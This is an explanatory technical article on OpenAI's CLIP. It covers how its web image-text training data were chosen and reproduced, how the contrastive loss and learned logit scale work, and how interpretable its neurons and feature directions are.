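# Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP): how it is trained, how it is built, and how interpretable its internal units are

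## What CLIP is and what it means for a unit to be interpretable

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a method for training two neural networks together, one for images and one for text. OpenAI released the first models trained this way in January 2021, and they are also called CLIP. The training data are image-text pairs, each made up of an image and the text found with it on the web. A contrastive loss trains the networks to produce similar outputs for an image and its own text, and dissimilar outputs for an image and the text of a different image.

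Researchers have since studied the image network extensively, because some of its units seem to respond to recognisable concepts. In a 2021 post on these "multimodal neurons", OpenAI described one that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Researchers disagree about how typical such units are and whether CLIP has more of them than other vision networks.

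### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector (an ordered list of numbers). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and the final vector each one produces is called an embedding. In ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, the image encoder turns a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, into an embedding of 512 numbers. The text encoder also turns a sentence into 512 numbers. The two embeddings must be the same length for CLIP to compare a picture with a sentence.

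The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the result, because it depends only on direction.

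### Zero-shot classification

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and used this comparison to classify images. They wrote a short description of each class, embedded the descriptions with the text encoder and the image with the image encoder, and chose the description whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the network is not trained on labelled examples of the task.

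Suppose the image is a photograph of a dog and there are three classes. The similarities below are invented, but the arithmetic is CLIP's.

| Description | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dog." | 0.27 | 27 | 99.3% |
| "A photo of a cat." | 0.22 | 22 | 0.7% |
| "A photo of a piggy bank." | 0.15 | 15 | under 0.001% |

The third column multiplies each similarity by the logit scale, a number that CLIP learns in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The last column applies a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. "Dog" already has the highest similarity in the second column, and the later steps only turn its small lead into a high probability. The probabilities compare only the labels on the list, so the classifier would still label a photograph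 of a toaster as a dog, cat or piggy bank.

Adding a fourth class takes one more sentence and no training. The embedded descriptions replace the learned weights in the last layer of an ordinary image classifier, so a zero-shot score depends partly on how the descriptions are worded. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, has two classes named "crane", the bird and the building machine, and the bare word doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over bare class names, and that averaging the embeddings from 80 different templates added another 3.5%.

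### What came before

Most image classifiers before CLIP chose from a fixed set of labels. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million labelled training images. A network trained on it ends in a layer with 1,000 outputs, and adding another class requires collecting labelled examples and training again. The network receives the labels only as index numbers, so nothing in it connects an output to a word.

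Attempts to learn from captions instead are much older than CLIP. Radford and colleagues trace them to 1999, when Mori and colleagues trained a model to predict the nouns and adjectives in text paired with images. The closest forerunner of zero-shot CLIP came from Facebook AI Research. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, took about 30 million Flickr photographs with English user comments and trained a network to predict which phrases, of one to five words, went with a photograph. To classify an image, they matched the class names to phrases and took the phrase with the highest score. Accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes was 11.5%. On the 326 classes whose names were in the system's dictionary of 142,806 phrases it was 35.2%, so missing vocabulary accounts for part of the low figure. (The network did have a head start, though: Li and colleagues began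 from weights already trained on ImageNet.)

CLIP's training method comes from radiology. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes ConVIRT, a system trained on X-rays and doctors' reports on them, with about 217,000 pairs for chests and 48,000 for bones. ConVIRT already had the two encoders, the shared space and a contrastive loss from image to text and from text to image. Radford and colleagues call CLIP a simplified version of ConVIRT, and Zhang and colleagues agree.

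CLIP simplifies ConVIRT's method. It trains both encoders from scratch, whereas ConVIRT's text encoder started from a language model already trained on clinical notes. It uses a linear map between each encoder and the shared space instead of a small nonlinear network. It only crops the training images, while ConVIRT also flipped, warped and blurred them and changed their colours. CLIP also trains on far more data, with 400 million pairs, more than 1,800 times as many as ConVIRT's chest collection.

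CLIP became widely known in 2021 for reaching 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. This matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 had trained. The CLIP model was a large vision transformer, and the best ImageNet system at the time scored 88.4%. Radford and colleagues warn against treating the rise from Li and colleagues' 11.5% to CLIP's 76.2% as a comparison of methods, because CLIP used ten times the data, nearly 100 times the computation per prediction and probably over 1,000 times the training computation. However, a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on the same Flickr collection as the older system matched its ImageNet score within a day on one graphics processor, which suggests that the method contributed something. Zero-shot CLIP beat a supervised linear classifier on ResNet-50 features on 16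 of 27 datasets, but did badly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes.

Many larger systems now use CLIP-like encoders. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, commonly join a separately trained CLIP-like image encoder to a large language model. LLaVA, an open model, froze OpenAI's ViT-L/14 encoder and trained a connecting layer to convert its outputs into a form the language model could use. The InternVL series, whose version 3.5 appeared in 2025, scaled its image encoder up to six billion parameters, about twenty times the size of the one in ViT-L/14. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, uses CLIP's text encoder to turn a prompt into vectors that guide the picture, and other developers use CLIP models to search image collections or to rank images by aesthetic quality. It is less clear whether the big commercial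 vision-language models use such encoders, because their makers have not published the architectures. Where the encoder's weights stay frozen, the language model receives only what the encoder outputs about an image, so what CLIP represents internally also affects the systems built on it.

### Neurons, directions and features

Interpretability researchers usually study a network one unit at a time. A unit is any internal part they examine by itself, and the simplest is the neuron. Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. In a convolutional network, a layer applies each filter at every place in the image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. Researchers count each channel as one neuron.

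A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, treated as a single axis. In a layer of two neurons with activations 5 and 10, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Directions are useful because a model may not have a single neuron for a concept it can recognise. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but when they searched for a "San Francisco" neuron, they didn't find one. They concluded that the information probably lay along a direction, or in some more complicated arrangement.

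"Feature" is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first is any function of the input, but that would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second is any property that people can understand, but that would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model has learned before any chemist has discovered it. The third, which they preferred but admitted is slightly circular, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. For CLIP, it is enough to define a feature more loosely, as a property of the input that the network represents with either one neuron or a direction. A feature in this sense need not be a property that a person could recognise.

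A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images that excite the neuron to check whether it was detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, suggesting that it was not. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to understand, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each represents 25 possible relations between their meanings.

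One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

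In superposition, features interfere with each other. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. This is tolerable if neighbouring features are rarely active at the same time, which is why superposition suits sparse features. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their findings from toy networks apply to real ones.

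*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition and polysemanticity are distinct. Superposition may cause some of the polysemantic neurons observed in networks, but in toy models it can also produce neurons with a single meaning. The textbook account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) helps explain how a neuron can have several meanings. The architecture fixes the neurons as axes, but training chooses the feature directions, so one axis can overlap with several of them. This can happen even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, if a layer of two neurons represents two features at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features although nothing is in superposition.

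In some parts of a network, it makes little sense to ask what a single neuron means. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function, which a layer applies to each coordinate separately, sets the coordinates apart from other directions and makes features more likely to line up with them. The residual stream of a transformer (the running sum to which each layer adds its output) has no activation function applied to it. One could rotate all its vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that take them as input, and the network would behave identically. CLIP's shared embedding space can also be rotated, since applying the same rotation to every image and text embedding leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged.

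### Three meanings of "interpretable"

When researchers call a unit interpretable, they may mean any of three things.

A unit is most commonly called interpretable when a person can name what it responds to. Researchers usually find the name by collecting the images that activate the unit most strongly and looking for what they have in common. OpenAI based its statement that most neurons in one CLIP model were "readily interpretable" on this kind of inspection, together with images generated to activate each neuron. Such names are easy to come up with, but they can be wrong. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object.

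In a stricter sense, a unit is interpretable if a person can predict its response to a new image. For example, the twenty images that activate a neuron most strongly might all show dogs on grass, so someone names it "dog". If the neuron then doesn't respond to a dog on a sofa, the name has failed as a prediction, even though it fitted all twenty images. Experiments with people can measure this kind of understanding. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large one, which found no practically relevant differences between the vision models it covered.

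Finally, people may mean that changing the unit changes the network's output in the way its name suggests. A neuron that responds to every dog, with or without a sofa, might not meet this standard. Later layers might make little use of it, or other neurons might carry the same information, so that setting it to zero would leave the answer "dog" unchanged. Conversely, a unit that nobody can name may have a strong and consistent effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that many of the features researchers have extracted as directions are much closer to having a single meaning than neurons are, but that there is evidence of a causal influence on behaviour for only some of them.

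Olah and colleagues' study of curve detectors, a family of neurons in InceptionV1, shows how much work it takes to do more than name a neuron. They generated images to excite the neurons and collected the natural images that excited them most, and both sets showed curves. They drew artificial curves of varying orientation and curvature, and the neurons responded as curve detectors should. They traced which later neurons used the curve detectors' output and found that these included detectors of circles and spirals. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original. Even with this evidence, they could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also excites the neurons.

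Calling evidence "causal" also requires specifying which cause and effect it concerns. Generating an image that excites a neuron shows that something in the image causes the neuron to respond, but not what effect the neuron has later in the network. One of OpenAI's demonstrations on CLIP has a similar limitation. It used a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Adding text that activates this neuron to an image of a dog led the model to classify the dog as a piggy bank. But the added text changes the activations of many neurons at once, so the misclassification alone doesn't show what that neuron contributed.

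The evidence on CLIP does not cover these meanings equally. Inspecting single neurons mostly supports names, as do methods that split the embedding into parts and attach text to them. Experiments with people can test prediction. To find out whether a unit does what its name implies, researchers have to delete it, amplify it or replace its value, and then look at the output.

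## The training data: image-text pairs from the web

The text paired with CLIP's training images is its only source of labels, so the choice of pairs affects which concepts its units can learn to represent. OpenAI collected 400 million pairs and never released them. Most of what outsiders know about the dataset comes from a few sentences in Radford and colleagues' paper and from other groups' attempts to reproduce it.

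### How OpenAI chose the pairs

Existing datasets were too small or had poor captions. The crowd-labelled datasets MS-COCO and Visual Genome had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million photographs, but many of their titles were automatic file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG, and some descriptions were camera exposure settings. When Radford and colleagues kept only the photographs with a title or description in natural English, 15 million remained.

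They therefore searched public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The query list began with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They added bigrams (two-word phrases) whose words occur together much more often than by chance, and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Finally, they added any missing entries from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They accepted up to 20,000 pairs per query and called the resulting dataset WebImageText.

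If every query had reached the limit of 20,000 pairs, the dataset could have held 10 billion. It holds 400 million, an average of 800 per query if each pair counts once, so most queries must have returned far fewer than 20,000.

Xu, Xie and colleagues at Meta (2023) reconstructed the procedure in *Demystifying CLIP Data* and called their version MetaCLIP. Just over half of the 500,000 entries in their list are single words from Wikipedia. They applied the list to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 1.6 billion English pairs whose text contained at least one entry. They discarded the other English pairs, about half of the total, including many whose text was only a date or an identification number.

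The matches were uneven. About 114,000 entries matched no texts. About 16,000 entries, or 3.2% of the list, each matched more than 20,000 texts, and together they accounted for roughly 95% of all matches. The most common entry was "of", with 120 million matches, and "photo" had 54 million. OpenAI has not named its web sources, so its counts may have differed.

### What the limit does to common and rare concepts

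Suppose a pool of captions contains three words of interest. The counts below are invented, and the limit is OpenAI's 20,000.

| Word | Captions in the pool | Chance of selecting each caption | Captions selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2,000,000 | 1% | 20,000 |
| teapot | 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| axolotl | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 |

Pictures of dogs outnumber pictures of axolotls by 500 to 1 in the pool and by 5 to 1 after selection. The limit removes pictures of dogs without adding any of axolotls, so axolotls make up a larger share of what remains. A concept with no pairs in the pool still has none after selection.

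Most captions match several entries, 3.5 on average in Xu and colleagues' pool. Their algorithm makes a separate random draw for each matched entry and keeps the pair if any draw succeeds. With a limit of *t* and *n*ᵢ captions matching entry *i*, the probability of keeping a pair is:

$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_i\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_i}\right)\right)$$

A caption that mentions a dog and a teapot is therefore kept with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.6, or about 41%, and one that mentions a dog and an axolotl is always kept. This favours captions that contain more entries or rarer ones, and it makes the limit only approximate. Xu and colleagues write that just 20,000 captions containing "photo" remain, but their algorithm must leave more, because it keeps every "photo" caption that also contains a rare entry.

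### What the captions name

The query list includes the titles of Wikipedia articles, so it covers people, places, companies, films and events as well as ordinary nouns. It also includes single words from Wikipedia, which add adjectives and words for moods. Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset built for training captioning systems, is less varied. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) notes that it contains no proper nouns, so a model trained only on that dataset would never see a picture captioned with the name "Spider-Man" or "San Francisco".

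CLIP's abilities are indirect evidence of what OpenAI's captions contained, because the model was trained from scratch and could have learned names only from them. Xu and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 zero-shot on 26 datasets. It picked the right country out of 211 for 32% of photographs, the right facial expression out of seven for 57% of faces, and the right model for 78% of cars. At least some of the captions must have named countries, emotions and brands, which makes the region and person neurons that OpenAI later reported less surprising.

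Many web images also contain writing, on shop signs, packaging, posters and screenshots. OpenAI's rule selected pairs by their text alone, so it did not exclude these images. When a caption repeats words visible in the image, a network that can read them can easily match the two. CLIP learned to read to some extent. In the same tests, ViT-L/14 identified 76% of handwritten digits. It also correctly classified 69% of film-review sentences, shown as images of text, as positive or negative, compared with about 50% for guessing. Outsiders don't have access to the dataset, so they can't count how many of its images contain writing.

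### Replacements for OpenAI's dataset

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released the first large public substitute. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes how its team collected images and captions from Common Crawl and used OpenAI's released CLIP model to keep only pairs whose image and text embeddings were sufficiently similar. The team published the images' web addresses, the captions and the CLIP embeddings. LAION-5B extended the method to 5.85 billion pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

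LAION-400M is the same size as OpenAI's dataset, but in Xu and colleagues' tests a ViT-L/14 trained on it scored 72.7% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's model. The LAION model was much better at recognising cars, at 89.5% against 77.8%.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that LAION imitates WebImageText but depends on OpenAI's CLIP as a filter. A pair that CLIP failed to match is unlikely to be in the dataset, even if its caption was accurate. So if a LAION-trained network has a unit much like one in OpenAI's network, the two findings are not fully independent, because OpenAI's model helped filter the newer network's training data.

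DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for methods of choosing training data, supplies a common pool of 12.8 billion unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. Its best-known subset, DataComp-1B, was also filtered with a CLIP model. Xu and colleagues used their own word-matching rule to select a billion pairs from the DataComp pool, and a ViT-B/32 trained on them reached 65.4% on ImageNet. The same model reached 67.3% with a billion pairs from their own pool and 65.5% with 400 million. They suspect that DataComp's software had already missed good data because it collected only image addresses beginning with "http", which excludes the relative addresses some websites use.

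MetaCLIP chooses pairs without using a trained CLIP model, which let Xu and colleagues measure what each selection step contributes. They trained the same ViT-B/32 architecture on different datasets, each time on 12.8 billion pairs, counting repeats.

| Training data | Distinct pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random web pairs, any language | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Random English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
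| Pairs that match the list, no limit | 400 million | 60.8% |
| Pairs that match the list, no limit | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| Pairs that match the list, limit of 20,000 | 400 million | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's dataset | 400 million | 63.4% |

Removing three quarters of the matching pairs raised accuracy by 3.6 points. The exact limit made little difference, with 15,000 giving 65.5% and 35,000 giving 65.4%. But the unlimited set was better for cars (77.0% against 70.7%) and handwritten digits (58.2% against 41.5%). The digits "1", "2" and "3" are among the twenty most common entries in the pool, so the limit may have removed useful examples of them.

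More data helped when the selection remained balanced. With a larger pool and the same limit, Xu and colleagues obtained a billion pairs, and ViT-L/14's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 79.0%. Raising the limit to 170,000 gave 2.5 billion pairs but increased accuracy only to 79.2%, and the average over 26 tasks fell slightly, from 70.2% to 69.8%. Their experiments show that data matters a great deal. They also conclude that data explains CLIP's success more than architecture or training objective does, but they varied only the data, so their results can't support that ranking. Testing it requires experiments that hold the data fixed and change the supervision.

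Two details of MetaCLIP's training data matter when examining its units. Xu and colleagues blurred faces before training, which may be why their ViT-L/14, trained on 400 million pairs, recognised facial expressions less accurately than OpenAI's (46.5% against 56.9%). They also selected pairs to balance the words in the captions, without using the images. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) argues that this would balance the visual content only if captions matched their images perfectly, and proposes also clustering the images and sampling from the clusters.

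*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method beyond English, with separate word lists drawn from Wikipedia in 329 languages. Each language needs its own limit, because a limit high enough for English would leave common words dominant in a language with few pairs. In the English data, entries below the limit accounted for 6% of matches, so the researchers set each language's limit to give the same proportion. English makes up 44% of the resulting dataset. Since the English part is about as large as MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion pairs, the whole should be near 6 billion.

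Adding non-English pairs reduced ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8%. It raised the larger ViT-H/14's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, but only when each training step also processed 2.3 times as many pairs, to keep the number of English pairs processed the same. With the total number of pairs processed held constant, replacing English data with worldwide data raised ViT-H/14's accuracy on a landmark test from 52.8% to 65.8%, while its accuracy on Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world, stayed at 37.2%.

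### How accuracy depends on a concept's frequency

Udandarao and colleagues asked whether CLIP does better on concepts that appear more often in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions, and counted them in five training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. They searched the captions for each concept's word and the images with an automatic tagger, and counted a pair only if the concept appeared in both. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

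For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count *n*:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points. If *b* were 10 points and a concept with 100 examples had an accuracy of 40%, reaching 50% would take 1,000 examples, 60% 10,000 and 70% 100,000. The values of *a* and *b* vary between models and tasks, but the relation held for convolutional networks and vision transformers, in both classification and retrieval.

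Models might do well on frequent concepts only because the training set contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially, but it still rose with concept frequency. The same relation appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a different mix of concepts.

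Over two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test images of 290 especially rare concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may be because these concepts are hard to recognize, not because they are rare, since small snakes are hard to tell apart even with plenty of examples.

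Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's performance isn't really "zero-shot", but that depends on what the term means. Radford and colleagues meant that the model had no labelled examples of the task, which is consistent with the frequency results. Those results are evidence against the stronger idea that CLIP recognises concepts it has never encountered.

The straight line also describes averages over groups of concepts with similar counts, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of any single concept. And because the main analysis compares different concepts, it can't fully separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other differences between common and rare things. The MetaCLIP experiments help separate them because they changed the data and tested the same concepts. On a test of bird species, a ViT-B/32 scored 50.8% when trained on all 1.6 billion matching pairs and 63.4% when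 trained on the 400 million that remained after the limit. For any name below the limit, the two sets contain exactly the same pairs. With the same amount of training, the second model saw each pair about 32 times and the first saw it about 8 times. A concept's share of the training therefore seems to matter, as well as the number of different examples.

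## The training objective: matching images with their captions

OpenAI first tried training a model to predict the caption from the image, but abandoned this because it was too slow.

### Why OpenAI gave up predicting captions

Radford and colleagues trained an image network, a ResNet-50, together with a transformer, a type of network widely used for language, to produce each image's caption. The transformer had 63 million parameters and used twice as much computation as the ResNet-50. This system learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a much simpler one that predicted a bag of words, meaning which words the caption contained, regardless of order.

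CLIP's developers attributed the difficulty of predicting a caption's exact words to the variety of text on the web. A photograph of a dog on a beach might come with "Our dog at the seaside", "Max's first swim!" or a remark about the weather, and the picture doesn't determine which. The developers therefore trained a model on an easier task, identifying which of many whole texts came with the image. With the same bag-of-words representation of the text, this model learned four times faster than the one that predicted words, and about twelve times faster than the captioning system.

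These speeds refer to zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which mainly tests whether a model can name the object in a picture. A captioning system might learn other things that ImageNet doesn't measure, such as how objects are arranged.

### The loss, step by step

Each training step takes a batch of *N* image-text pairs. The encoders embed the *N* images and the *N* texts, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This gives a table of *N* rows and *N* columns. The *N* entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The other *N*² − *N* entries belong to false pairs, which combine an image with the text of a different image. (Most papers call them negatives.)

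CLIP multiplies every entry by the logit scale and applies a softmax to each row, which gives the probability that an image belongs with each of the texts. The cross-entropy for the row is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true text. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. CLIP then does the same with each column, to match each text to an image, and averages the two results. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image *i* and text *j*, and α is the logit scale, the contrastive loss is:

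$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right)$$

Training needs the false pairs because, if it only raised the similarity of true pairs, the encoders could reach a perfect score by giving every image and every text the same vector.

Comparing similarities across rows and down columns reveals different errors. A vague text such as "nice picture" might have a similarity of about 0.2 with every image in the batch. The highest value in each row could still be for the correct text, but the values in the "nice picture" column would be too close together to clearly identify its matching image.

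Suppose a batch has three pairs with these similarities:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Image 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Every row and every column contains the same three numbers, so all six cross-entropies are equal and one row is enough to calculate the loss. The logit scale starts at 1/0.07, or about 14.3, and can rise to 100.

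| | Cosine similarity | Probability at scale 14.3 | Probability at scale 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 0.30 | 57.8% | 99.3% |
| More similar false pair | 0.25 | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| Less similar false pair | 0.20 | 13.9% | 0.005% |
| Loss | | 0.55 | 0.007 |

Guessing at random among three texts would give a loss of 1.10. Both columns of probabilities use the same embeddings, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the scale.

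### Why the hardest false pairs matter most

Training adjusts the encoders according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when a similarity changes slightly. For the cross-entropy *L*ᵢ of a single row, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, times the scale:

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\alpha\,(p_{ij}-y_{ij})$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the softmax probability, and the target *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 for the true pair and 0 for a false one. The full loss adds the corresponding term for the column and divides the sum by 2*N*. Training raises the similarity when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

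In the example, the gradients at the starting scale of 14.3 are −6.0 for the true pair, 4.0 for the more similar false pair and 2.0 for the less similar one. They sum to zero, as they do in every row. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) describes this as a balance between the pull on the true pair and the total push on the false ones. The softmax divides the push according to similarity, so the most similar false pair gets the largest share. Raising the scale from 14.3 to 100 increases the more similar false pair's push from twice that of the other to about 148 times as much.

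A "hard" false pair might be a photograph of a husky with a caption describing a wolf. To separate them, the encoders must use a feature that differs between huskies and wolves, whereas almost any feature will separate the husky from a caption about a kitchen.

Wang and Liu tested how much it matters that the loss pushes some false pairs apart harder than others. They used contrastive training on images alone, where a true pair is two altered versions of one picture. When they replaced the loss with one that pushed all false pairs apart equally, the networks did clearly worse on later tasks. When the equal push applied only to the nearest false pairs, the results were competitive again. When it applied only to the single nearest false pair, the network learned nothing useful.

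Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) report similar evidence for images and text in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. They trained with batches of about 16,000 true pairs, which give 268 million false pairs per batch, and ignored all but an average of 1.6 false pairs for each true one. Keeping a random selection reduced accuracy, keeping only the easiest didn't work at all, and keeping the hardest almost preserved the original accuracy. This fits the gradient formula well, but the loss was different from CLIP's, and the image encoder was frozen, so the experiment mainly shows what matters for training the text encoder.

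The loss rewards the encoders only for distinctions that help separate the texts in a batch. A batch rarely contains both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", so training does little to make the encoders represent which animal is chasing the other.

### What the learned scale does

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without a logit scale, the softmax over a large batch would be almost flat. CLIP used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. At that size, even if every true pair scored 1 and every false pair scored −1, which is impossible in practice, each true pair would get a probability of only 0.02%.

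A larger scale lets the encoders reach a low loss with small differences in similarity. If all 32,767 false pairs in a row have the same similarity, the true pair's similarity must be 1.05 higher than theirs to give it a probability of 99% at a scale of 14.3, but only 0.15 higher at a scale of 100. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) reports that, in trained networks, the gap in similarity between true and false pairs was smaller when the scale was fixed at 100 than when it was fixed at 14.3. This explains why CLIP often gives true pairs only slightly higher similarities than false ones.

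CLIP learns the scale by gradient descent along with its other weights, storing it as a logarithm so that it stays positive. Raising the scale reduces a row's loss whenever the true pair's similarity is above the row's average similarity, weighted by the softmax probabilities. In the example, that average is 0.272 at the starting scale, below the true pair's 0.30, so the scale rises. Raising the scale can increase the loss when a false pair is more similar than the true one. If the true pair had a similarity of 0.25 and one of the false pairs had 0.30, raising the scale from 14.3 to 100 would increase the loss from 1.26 to 5.01. The scale therefore works as a measure of confidence, and it tends to grow as the encoders improve.

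Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100 because training became unstable without a cap. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports that every CLIP model in its study ended with a temperature of exactly 0.01, which is a scale of 100. The scale had therefore reached the cap in all of these models, and might have kept rising without it.

*Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) compares six fixed scales for further training of a pretrained CLIP model. The loss stayed high at 14, was lowest at 100 and rose slightly at 142 and 200. This is weak evidence that 100 is best in general, because the model's embeddings had developed under a scale of 100. The loss also changes with the scale even when the embeddings stay the same, as in the example, so a lower loss doesn't by itself mean better embeddings.

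### Large batches and false pairs that aren't false

Each batch contains 32,768 pairs, so each training step compares over a billion image-text combinations. Radford and colleagues divided this work among many processors and went through the 400 million pairs 32 times, or about 390,000 steps. They point out that each step resembles a new classification dataset with 32,768 classes, one example per class, and captions as the class names.

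Large batches help because they are more likely to contain hard false pairs. A concept with 20,000 pairs in a dataset of 400 million will appear on average 1.6 times in a random batch of 32,768. In a batch of 256, it would appear about once in every 78 batches, and hardly ever in the same batch as a similar concept of the same rarity.

Larger batches improve accuracy only up to a point. Zhai and colleagues trained models with CLIP's loss on nine billion examples and found that accuracy was highest with a batch of about 98,000 and lower at 307,000. When the number of examples is fixed, a larger batch means fewer weight updates, which probably explains part of the drop.

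Large batches also contain more false negatives, which are "false" pairs whose text fits the image. If two photographs of dogs on beaches have the captions "a dog on a beach" and "a dog by the sea", the loss counts each caption as wrong for the other photograph. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) counts such cases for chest X-rays, where the problem is extreme because many reports make the same statements. The sentence "No lung opacity" was compatible with an average of 85 images besides its own in a batch of 128, and with 686 in a batch of 1,024. In both cases, that is 67% of the false pairs for that sentence. A larger batch therefore increases the number of false negatives but leaves their share about the same. Even for "fracture", a rare finding, 1.7% of the false pairs were compatible.

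The effect of a false negative depends on how similar its text is to the image's own caption. If the two texts are identical, the encoder gives them the same embedding, so neither can have a probability above 50%, and the push away from the copy only weakens the pull towards the caption. If the texts differ slightly, the remaining pull is along the difference between them. For example, if the captions are "a dog on a beach in Cornwall" and "a dog on a beach in Devon", training moves the first photograph's embedding towards whatever distinguishes Cornwall from Devon. The photograph may contain no clue to the location, in which case the encoder learns noise, or the encoder may learn to recognise a coastline or read a sign.

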